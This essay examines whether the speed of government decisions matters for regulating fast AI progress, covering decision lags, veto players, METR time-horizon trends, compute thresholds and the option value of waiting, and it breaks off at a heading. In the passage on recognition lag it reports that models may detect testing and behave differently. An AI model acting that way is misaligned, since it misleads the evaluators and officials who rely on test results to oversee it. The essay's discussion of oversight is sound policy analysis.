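# Does the speed of government decisions matter for managing fast AI progress?

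## What decision speed is and why AI raises the question

Decision speed is how quickly a government responds to a problem with a binding rule. Economists and political scientists have long studied it in recessions, wars and epidemics. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the subject because AI companies release noticeably more capable systems every few months, while a major law often takes years to write, pass and put into force.

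People disagree about what follows from that gap. Some want governments to decide faster, while others think slow procedure protects the public from bad rules and concentrated power. Some would rather slow the technology than hurry lawmakers, and others want governments to write rules now that take effect only when AI systems reach a stated level of ability. Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much public consent is worth, but much of it is factual and depends on which part of a government's response is slow and how fast AI is actually progressing.

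### Four lags

A government's response time includes several delays. Recognition lag is the time between a problem arising and the government learning of it. Decision lag is the time from then until the government makes a binding decision. Implementation lag is the time before that decision takes effect. Correction lag arises only when a decision proves wrong, and lasts until the government changes it.

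Suppose criminals start using voice-cloning software to empty bank accounts in two invented countries, Arden and Brell. Arden's banks don't have to report such fraud, so its ministry notices only after ten months. The minister signs a decree two weeks later, but the banks have had no warning and need nine months to install the caller checks that the decree requires. Brell's banks must report new kinds of fraud, so its government knows within a month. Parliament argues for eight months while the banks prepare, and the checks start two months after the vote. Arden decided sixteen times faster than Brell, but its citizens waited 19.5 months for protection, compared with 11 months in Brell.

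Suppose both rules turn out to lock out customers who speak through a voice synthesizer. Arden's minister amends the decree in two weeks, while Brell's parliament needs another eight months. Arden's quick procedure helped little at the start, when the delay had other causes, but it helped a great deal once there was a mistake to fix.

### Who must agree, and at which level

Comparisons of governments usually distinguish three forms. In a consensus-based government, many parties or states must agree before the government can act. In a federal government, national and regional governments each have their own powers. In a centralized government, one national authority can decide for the whole country.

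These labels describe different things, since consensus is about how many must agree and federalism is about which level of government holds power. A country can make every decision in its capital and still need five coalition parties to agree. Real systems mix the two, including the five that matter most for AI rules.

| System | Who must agree to a law for the whole territory | Where power sits |
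|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission proposes; the Parliament and a weighted majority of the 27 member governments must agree, and all 27 on some matters, such as tax | Shared; member states keep wide powers and do much of the enforcing |
| Germany | Coalition partners, the Bundestag and, for many laws, the Bundesrat, where the state governments vote | Divided; the 16 states carry out most federal laws |
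| United States | The House, the Senate (where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate) and the president, unless Congress overrides a veto | Divided; the 50 states legislate for themselves within limits that federal law sets |
| United Kingdom | Usually one party with a majority in the House of Commons; the House of Lords can delay most bills | Mostly in London; Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have devolved powers |
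| China | The leadership of the Communist Party | Formally in Beijing; provinces and cities carry out policy and often try it out first |

The usual labels fit the United States worst. Its national legislature is among the hardest to move, but a president can act alone wherever Congress has already delegated the power. Delegation means that a legislature gives an agency or official the power to decide within set limits. A state where one party holds both the governorship and the legislature can also act while the federal government is deadlocked. Federalism therefore slows decisions that need agreement between levels of government, but can speed up decisions that one level may make alone.

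### Veto players

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, gives the best-known account of why the number who must agree should matter. A veto player is a person or body without whose agreement policy cannot change. For example, suppose the strictness of AI safety rules runs from 0 to 10 and the present rule is at 2. Each player has a favorite point and accepts any change that lands closer to it than the present rule does. A player who favors 6 accepts anything between 2 and 10, and a player who favors 4 accepts anything between 2 and 6, so the two can agree on any point from 2 to 6. If a third player favors 2.5, that player accepts only 2 to 3, so all three can agree only within that range. If a fourth favors 1 and wants looser rules, no change is acceptable to all four.

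Tsebelis calls the set of changes that every player accepts the winset of the status quo. A new player can shrink this set or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it, so more veto players should make change rarer. But the players' preferences matter as well as their number, and four like-minded coalition parties may change policy more easily than two hostile chambers. In the example, adding a player who favors 5 would have changed nothing, because the player at 4 was already the tighter constraint.

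The theory is about whether policy can change, not how many months a change takes. Bargaining probably takes longer when the winset is narrow, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The same logic applies to repeal, so a system that is slow to adopt a bad policy may also be slow to repeal it.

As technology changes, a rule can become less effective without anyone voting on it. Suppose AI systems improve until the rule at 2 protects people only as well as a rule at 0 once did. The player who favors 1 will now accept anything up to 2, and all four players can agree on a change. In this example, they agree only after protection has fallen, and the most they can agree on is restoring the original level of protection.

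### The pacing problem and two dilemmas

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which scholars of technology law call the pacing problem. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, trace it to incremental laws that take several years to enact. Slow enactment is only part of the difficulty, so a faster legislature would not fully solve it.

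The Collingridge dilemma is the reason to doubt that faster decisions would solve the problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects and hardest once they are clear, because by then businesses and habits have grown up around it. A legislature that acts immediately therefore has to act with little knowledge of those effects.

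Advisers to governments now speak of an "evidence dilemma" for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees from more than 30 countries, explains that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists, emphasizes the risk of waiting, warning that by the time the evidence exists, "it might be too late" to make the decisions that needed it. UN News (2026) puts this more mildly, saying that the technology may have moved on by then. In that case a government has wasted effort but can try again with fresher data, whereas a government that acts too late may not get a second try.

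Many of the problems that the UN panel lists contribute to recognition lag. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that the companies choose to share. Models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Most governments, including those of advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with changes in AI. Reforming parliamentary procedure would not shorten any of these delays.

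### How fast AI is moving

The most cited measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers pay skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each one takes. They then give the same tasks to an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with software tools, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon is likely to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent itself takes. The human times are for people new to the project, who lack the background an experienced employee would have.

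The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record, which starts in 2019, and at 130.8 days from 2023 on. The UN panel's range of four to seven months covers both figures. If a rule takes *L* days to make and the doubling time is *T*, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) in that time. If a law took two years to make, the horizon would be 13 times as long at the end as when drafting began at the slower rate, or 48 times as long at the faster one.

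Such multiples are easy to misread. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites two studies that found a doubling every four months since 2024 and concludes that models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. On METR's scale, those eight doublings would mean that models could handle tasks 250 times as long, provided the tasks are well specified and have checkable answers. They would not make models 250 times as dangerous or economically valuable.

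The measure has also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and by May 8 it was warning that readings above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgment lags behind. When the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

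*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that amounts to about five months of progress. The trend is therefore good enough for comparing AI's pace with a legislature's, but a poor basis for a law that must set an exact level of ability.

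A more serious doubt is whether test results carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. This is strong evidence against treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but weaker evidence that progress is slow, because the internal horizon was still growing.

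OpenAI's figures concern AI research itself. They bear on decision speed because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. If that took hold, the doubling time could shrink while a legislature was still debating. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) cited the company's figure that its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. The company's agents now finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*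 (2026). They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching over a training run but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

These numbers don't measure the share of AI research that AI now does, and nobody has a good single figure for that. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such counts because research has many bottlenecks, and it notes that people still set the priorities. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies and argues that most tests cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

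The closest thing to an outside check on the total effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data at Anthropic, another leading AI company, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the comparison included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Officials who rely on the public version therefore know less than the assessors did, which is an example of recognition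 lag.

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stall, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI accelerates AI research. A government therefore has to choose its procedures without knowing how fast they will need to be.

### What European experts expected

Ojanen and colleagues asked specialists whether governments could keep up with AI. Their study is a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. They invited 203 people in 2024 and heard from 29 over two rounds, mostly academics, think-tank staff and EU officials, with very few from industry. The first round included the statement that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. Of 22 respondents, 18 thought this likely or very likely and four were neutral. Most also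 called this outcome undesirable.

That is a small panel from one region, and its members answered before METR published its first time horizons in 2025, so the result shows little more than what informed people expected. The comments are more useful than the percentage. One respondent said democracies decide slowly because they have to consult every group in society. Another rejected the premise, arguing that regulation sets out the values new technologies must meet, and that a law that names no particular technology doesn't need to be updated for each new one. A third said the EU's AI Act took years to draft and still seemed rushed and premature to many.

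In the second round, the researchers asked what would keep the Act from going out of date. About 84% of respondents rated enough money and staff for the enforcing authorities as important, and 78% said the same of updating the rules through implementing and delegated acts, which the European Commission can adopt without passing a new law. Both measures concern the period after a law has passed, when a government has to apply and fix it. One respondent hoped the Act could adapt but added that such updates had been slow in the past.

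## The case for faster government decisions

People who want governments to decide faster argue that a rule that takes years to make will arrive too late or out of date. The best-known recent version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for vast numbers of AI systems working at the level of top experts.

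He concedes that governments have grave powers and that it is usually best not to use them too quickly. He also thinks that a detailed AI law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the worst risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where following a fixed list of requirements could put 95% of the effort into things that turned out to matter little. The company therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly require AI developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

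Amodei changed his position when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved good enough at hacking to threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He now wants independent testers to check every model above a set amount of computing power for the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that would speed up the other three. He wants the government to be able to block any model that fails. He worries that officials' first steps are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

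Much of his worry is about sudden harm. He warns that AI could quickly, or secretly, give a small group enormous power by routes that existing checks don't cover, such as drones that obey unlawful orders. A legislature may get no warning of a sudden harm, as it would of one that builds up gradually. But this is an awkward argument for speed alone, because only a rule already in force will stop a harm that arrives in a week, even if a law's passage is cut from 24 months to 12.

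Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. It sells the kind of model that the rules would cover, and it promised substantial money to support its legislative proposals. Established companies can pay for mandatory testing more easily than newcomers can, and the tighter chip export controls that Amodei favors would hold back Chinese competitors. But a government with the power to block releases could cost Anthropic a great deal. Amodei's claims about the pace of AI are easy to check against outside data, so the conflict of interest matters more for his choice of remedies than for those claims.

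In September, Amodei went further and said that the industry itself must slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what Amodei was asking for had already become law in Europe in August 2025. The EU needs more parties to agree than the United States does for most purposes, so cumbersome procedure can't be the only reason for Washington's delay. American lawmakers also hadn't wanted such rules.

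*The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticizes the EU for moving slowly, citing the AI Act, which took more than three years to pass. It blames layers of national and regional institutions for slowing European legislation. The think tank's researchers think the chance to set basic rules is shrinking as people deploy AI more widely. They also concede that the Act may have been premature and could lock institutions into the wrong approach. These criticisms are compatible, because a law that takes years to pass can still rest on early guesses.

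CFG also predicted that the Act would be hard to amend, but the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments in June 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. So the EU could amend the Act fairly quickly, at least when it mainly wanted a postponement.

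### Many decisions at once

Amodei mostly complains that each law takes too long. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is about what happens when many decisions have to be made at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

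Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about 10-fold and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. But if AI and human researchers each contributed one unit, a year later the humans would contribute about 1.05 units and the AI systems 25, a 13-fold increase in the total. Governments might then have to decide within a few years who may hold new weapons, what rights AI systems have and who owns resources in space, and some of those decisions would be hard to reverse.

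To show what this would feel like, they replay the last century at ten times its speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the administration had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

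That is evidence against hurrying, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't recommend it. They want governments to prepare early, so that less work remains when a decision falls due. For example, governments could test AI tools for advising officials and remove rules that needlessly hinder their use. They also think some delays have little to do with deliberation. According to a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Notice lets outsiders prepare, but careful thought about a vaccine doesn't require 15 days of it, so cutting this kind of delay is the most defensible way to speed up decisions.

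The Forethought argument depends on AI research feeding back into itself, and people interpret the recent evidence differently. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found AI progress running at about twice its earlier rate. Based on this, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson (2026) was more cautious. In *Updates from METR report*, he took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments had not prevented progress from doubling in speed, though one could still appear later.

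Specialist forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI agents would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. By early March, the estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, if a specialist's forecast looked outdated within two months, a legislature's assumptions about AI will probably be outdated within two years.

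### The arithmetic of delay

If AI capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) while officials spend *L* months making a rule. With a doubling time of four months, capability grows 64-fold (six doublings) during a 24-month rulemaking and 8-fold (three doublings) during a 12-month one.

| Time to make the rule | Capability doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
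|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 64-fold | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 24 months | 4,096-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold |

The size of the change depends only on the ratio *L*/*d*. Halving the lag from 24 months to 12 shrinks the change from 64-fold to 8-fold, and so does keeping the 24-month lag and lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight. For this purpose, slower AI progress can substitute for a faster legislature, which is why some people who share Amodei's worry propose pacing AI development instead. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every two months, a legislature that had cut its lag from 24 months to 12 would again face a 64-fold change.

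Four months is a reasonable but imprecise value for *d*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024. Small errors in *d* matter more when *L* is long. Across METR's interval, the change is 23-fold to 113-fold for a 24-month rule, and 5-fold to 11-fold for a 12-month rule. A government that decides quickly can therefore manage with less accurate forecasts, which seems to me a better reason for speed than the headline multiples.

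The delay begins when officials form their picture of the technology, which may be well before they start drafting. If Amodei is right that they are a year behind, they start three doublings late, and a rule that takes 12 months faces the same 64-fold change as one that takes 24 months but starts from current information.

If harm grows with AI capability, the last months of a delay do the most damage. Suppose the harm done each month doubles every four months, in step with capability, as infections can early in an epidemic. Over a 24-month decision process, about half of all the harm would come in the last four months. A government that decided four months sooner would avoid that half, although it would have cut the delay by only a sixth.

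### What the multiple measures

That last calculation assumes that harm grows in step with capability, which nobody has shown. METR's scale measures task length, not danger, and even on that scale a doubling isn't always the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more evenly, so this objection applies more to the early part of the trend than to recent doublings.

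The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of doubling time. CFG's researchers estimate that computing power and better algorithms together improve AI training 12-fold to 15-fold a year, which compounds to roughly 1,700-fold to 3,400-fold over the three years that the AI Act took. METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days gives about 48-fold over the same period. Growth on real work looks slower still, judging by the internal OpenAI data that Naam examined.

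Harm could grow faster or slower than any of these. Suppose that breaking into a hospital network takes a skilled person 30 hours. A model whose horizon doubles three times, from one hour to eight, is still unlikely to manage it. Two more doublings bring the horizon to 32 hours, and the break-in becomes a serious risk. Attackers can also try repeatedly and need only one success, while a company that wants AI to run its payroll needs it to work nearly every time. But retrying helps only on tasks where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

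So the multiple is a poor forecast of damage, but it does show that officials' assumptions about AI's abilities when they begin drafting will probably be wrong by the time they finish. That justifies quickly updating rules that depend on those assumptions, but it doesn't show that every month of delay is dangerous.

### How quickly use follows capability

Many harms depend on how widely people use AI, and organizations adopt it much more slowly than companies improve it. For example, the US military has a huge budget and a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, but it still needed an order to do so. In early January 2026, the Pentagon ordered its departments to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Traditional procurement can take years, as the public policy student Lorna Enow explains in *The 30-Day problem*.

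Cost can slow adoption too. Companies now get better answers from many models by using more computing power on each question. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that if a new model needs 100 times as much computing power per answer, its developer can at first run it on only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people. Governments and safety researchers would then have some time to study these systems before they spread.

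This gives lawmakers more time for harms that need wide adoption, such as unfair hiring software or large job losses. A legislature that takes two years to address those may well act in time. But this gives lawmakers little or no extra time for harms that a single capable user can cause, so the argument fits Amodei's list of four dangers better than it fits AI regulation in general.

Amodei also makes the opposite complaint, that slow government could delay useful products that AI helps to invent. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through American or European regulators, and he expects AI to swamp agencies with good candidates. He suggests that they decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trials. People would die waiting for delayed drugs. The delay would depend on how many applications an agency can process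 and have little to do with how fast AI capabilities grow.

### Which rules go out of date

A rule based on a technical quantity usually becomes outdated faster than one that sets a general duty. A duty to test models for serious dangers before release still makes sense after six doublings, but a numerical threshold may not. The clearest example is the use of training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight.

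Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. These thresholds are easy to check and spare small developers, but they work only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do.

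That link weakened soon after the EU wrote its rule. Running a trained model, called inference, also takes computing power. In September 2024, the month after the AI Act entered into force, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by doing much more inference on hard questions. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and given 10,000 times as much inference would therefore perform like a model trained with about 10^27 FLOP, far above the threshold.

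Ord cautions that many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of computing power, and that they help most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. But developers were raising that limit quickly. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much inference as the company's smallest reasoning model.

It is hard to fix the threshold by also counting inference, because the total would depend on how people use the model, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU and US thresholds and a voluntary British code all ignored inference. Ansari still thinks training thresholds are useful as a first screen. He also reviewed twenty ways to oversee models in use. Fifteen already have some commercial technology to support them, but none was adequate against a determined state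 running its own models.

Quick revision of the threshold would have helped here. Finishing the Act a year earlier would not have, because it would have contained the same sort of threshold and o1 would have undermined it just the same. The EU had already arranged for quick revision. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission could change the threshold on its own, and that France and Germany were pressing it to raise the number to spare local companies. More than eight months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

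At a four-month doubling time, that wait lasted about two doublings. No parliament was delaying the Commission. The difficulty was partly a real disagreement over raising the threshold, which would reduce the burden on developers of ordinary large models but do nothing about small models that use a lot of inference. Companies also want to know in advance which rules will apply to them, and a threshold that changes every few months makes planning harder.

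General duties have a drawback too, since somebody has to decide what they require. Ansari cites a critic of the AI Act who thinks the Act's broad idea of systemic risk leaves private companies to define the risks themselves. If regulators write guidance instead, they have the same problem of keeping up with new models, though an agency can usually rewrite guidance faster than a parliament can amend a law.

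### The claimed "democracy speed gap"

Some strategists think authoritarian governments have a speed advantage, which they call the "democracy speed gap". These governments can order the use of AI across the state without parliamentary debate, public consultation or court review. In Enow's illustration, China's leaders decide on a Monday to add a new model to their surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday. Democracies have to deal with privacy law, procurement rules and legislative oversight, which can take months or years.

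Enow, who studies at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, replies that speed without scrutiny lets mistakes grow. Her example is China's COVID-tracking apps, whose false positives confined millions of people, with no effective way to challenge the result. She adds that long deliberation can reveal risks, and credits the AI Act's slow passage for its provisions on bias and accountability. She thinks openness has other benefits, because private companies invest more where the state can't seize their work and allies share technology with governments they trust.

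COVID is her best example because it concerns how long errors last. The argument from investment and alliances is a weaker reply because it concerns who builds better AI, and a country could build AI well while governing it badly. She proposes that elected representatives set broad limits and that standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. The Commission's threshold illustrates a risk of this approach, since a body with the power to act quickly may still not use it.

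The "speed gap" also lumps together two kinds of decision. Enow's Chinese examples are mostly about a government using AI, while Amodei and CFG are concerned with governments restraining the companies that build it. A state that can install a surveillance system in a week may be no quicker than others to recognize that a new model is dangerous. Democratic governments can also decide quickly about their own use of AI. The Pentagon, for example, set its 30-day deadline by directive, without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

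## The case for slow government decisions

Defenders of slow procedure mostly accept that AI changes faster than the law, but they worry that a hasty rule will outlast the beliefs behind it. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) think lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute takes effect, companies reorganize around it and people who earn a living from compliance have a reason to defend it, so even a badly designed statute can survive for years.

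Dickinson and Frazier fear that a few states could set AI rules for the whole country. One of their examples is a California flammability rule for furniture fabric, which in effect became a national standard because one large market can set the terms for everyone who sells there. Possibly toxic flame retardants spread into homes across the country, and people understood the health harms only later.

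They also criticize compute thresholds, which o1 had already undermined in Europe, but they don't think general wording solves the problem. For example, Congress wrote the Copyright Act of 1976 to cover works in any medium "now known or later developed", but courts still struggle to apply it to works that people make with AI.

Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. If a chatbot spreads a damaging falsehood about someone, a court can ask whether the company was at fault, as it would with a newspaper. If a self-driving car crashes, a court can ask whether the design was defective. Lawsuits also bring out facts about failures that no legislature could have predicted. Courts can be slow, but Dickinson and Frazier think slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in a mistake.

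Lawsuits work best for harms that are limited in size and have an identifiable victim. They usually come after someone has been hurt, and they compensate the victim only if the defendant can pay, which no company could do for a pandemic. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) acknowledges a strong case against broad advance rules, but also that the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons are hard to dismiss. Dickinson and Frazier would allow narrow, temporary statutes for such gaps.

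Existing law already applies to AI. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. Regulators can also use consumer protection law and order product recalls. The benefit of a new AI law is therefore only the additional harm it would prevent.

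### The option value of waiting

Rinehart borrows his main argument from finance. A company that may build a factory, but doesn't have to, holds a "real option". Waiting has value because the company may learn something that changes its mind. A regulator that hasn't yet made a rule holds the same kind of option.

Economists developed a version of this idea for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to develop wild land, which is hard to turn back into wilderness. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

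A simple model shows when waiting is worth it. Suppose a rule has an unrecoverable cost *C* and addresses a risk that is real with probability *p*. If the risk is real, each period without the rule does harm *H*. Otherwise, the rule achieves nothing.

A government that acts now pays *C* whatever the truth turns out to be. A government that waits one period learns the truth first. If the risk is real, it suffers *H* and then pays *C* for the rule. If not, it pays nothing. Its expected cost is therefore *p*(*H* + *C*), and waiting is cheaper when *p*(*H* + *C*) < *C*. Subtracting *pC* from both sides gives:

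*pH* < (1 − *p*)*C*

A government should wait to adopt a rule if *pH* < (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that the rule turns out to be needed, *H* is the harm from waiting if it is needed, and *C* is the cost of the rule. The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of a needless rule. Suppose *p* = 0.3 and *C* = 10, and a government that waits adopts the rule later if it is needed. If *H* = 10, the expected total of harm and rule costs is 6 for waiting and 10 for acting now, so the government should wait. If *H* = 40, the total for waiting rises to 15, so the government should act now. Acting now becomes the better choice when *H* exceeds about 23.

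Now suppose the government can repeal a rule that turns out to be needless and recover a share *r* of its cost. Acting now costs *C* if the risk is real and (1 − *r*)*C* if it isn't, so acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C* < *pH*. With *H* = 10 and *r* = 0.8, the left side is 1.4 and the right side is 3, so the government should act, even though the danger is the same as before.

| Harm per period (*H*) | Share recovered on repeal (*r*) | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
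|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Wait |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 15 | Act |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 6 | Act |

Dickinson and Frazier's claim that statutes are hard to change thus implies that *r* is low. With *H* = 10, acting is the better choice once the government can recover more than about 57% of the cost. They suggest raising that share with tools such as sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. But they doubt that legislators will do the necessary work, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. Whether governments do repeal bad rules is an empirical question, and the EU's quick amendment of the AI Act is at least one sign that they can change laws.

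### What the model assumes

In the model, one period is enough to learn the truth. If learning takes three periods and *H* = 10, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (30 + 10) = 12, and acting now is better. If the harm doubles each period, from 10 to 20, the expected loss reaches 12 after only two periods. Fast AI progress therefore weakens the case for waiting unless officials also learn faster.

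The case for waiting also depends on knowledge arriving whatever the government does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher's result rests on it. For AI, this assumption could be wrong in ways that favor either waiting or acting. A ban on some use of AI would stop people from finding out how that use goes, which is a reason not to ban it yet. But if companies choose which test results to share, officials may learn little just by waiting. In that case, a cheap disclosure rule may be the best way to find out whether a more expensive rule is necessary.

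A third assumption is that society can bear the harm while it waits and then recover. If waiting could end in a catastrophe, there may be no later chance to use what was learned. A company's actions can also be irreversible. Once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall the copies. The argument against a government rushing into a rule may then also be an argument for stopping a company from rushing into a release.

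The model assumes that a government that waits can act as soon as it learns the truth, but most legislatures can't. Suppose one needs two periods to pass a law, and that *H* = 10. If it starts only after a period of learning, the public goes three periods without protection, and the expected cost is 12. If it starts drafting at once and drops the bill if the risk turns out not to be real, the expected cost is 0.3 × (20 + 10) = 9. The model supports delaying the commitment but not the preparation, which a slow government has more reason than a fast one to start early.

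*Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that "delay carries its own risks". LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, also wants governments to keep their options open. It sees a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, and deep uncertainty about what such AI would do. Rinehart starts from similar uncertainty but recommends restraint. They differ partly over whether a government that has done little in advance will still have useful options later.

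### Time to adapt

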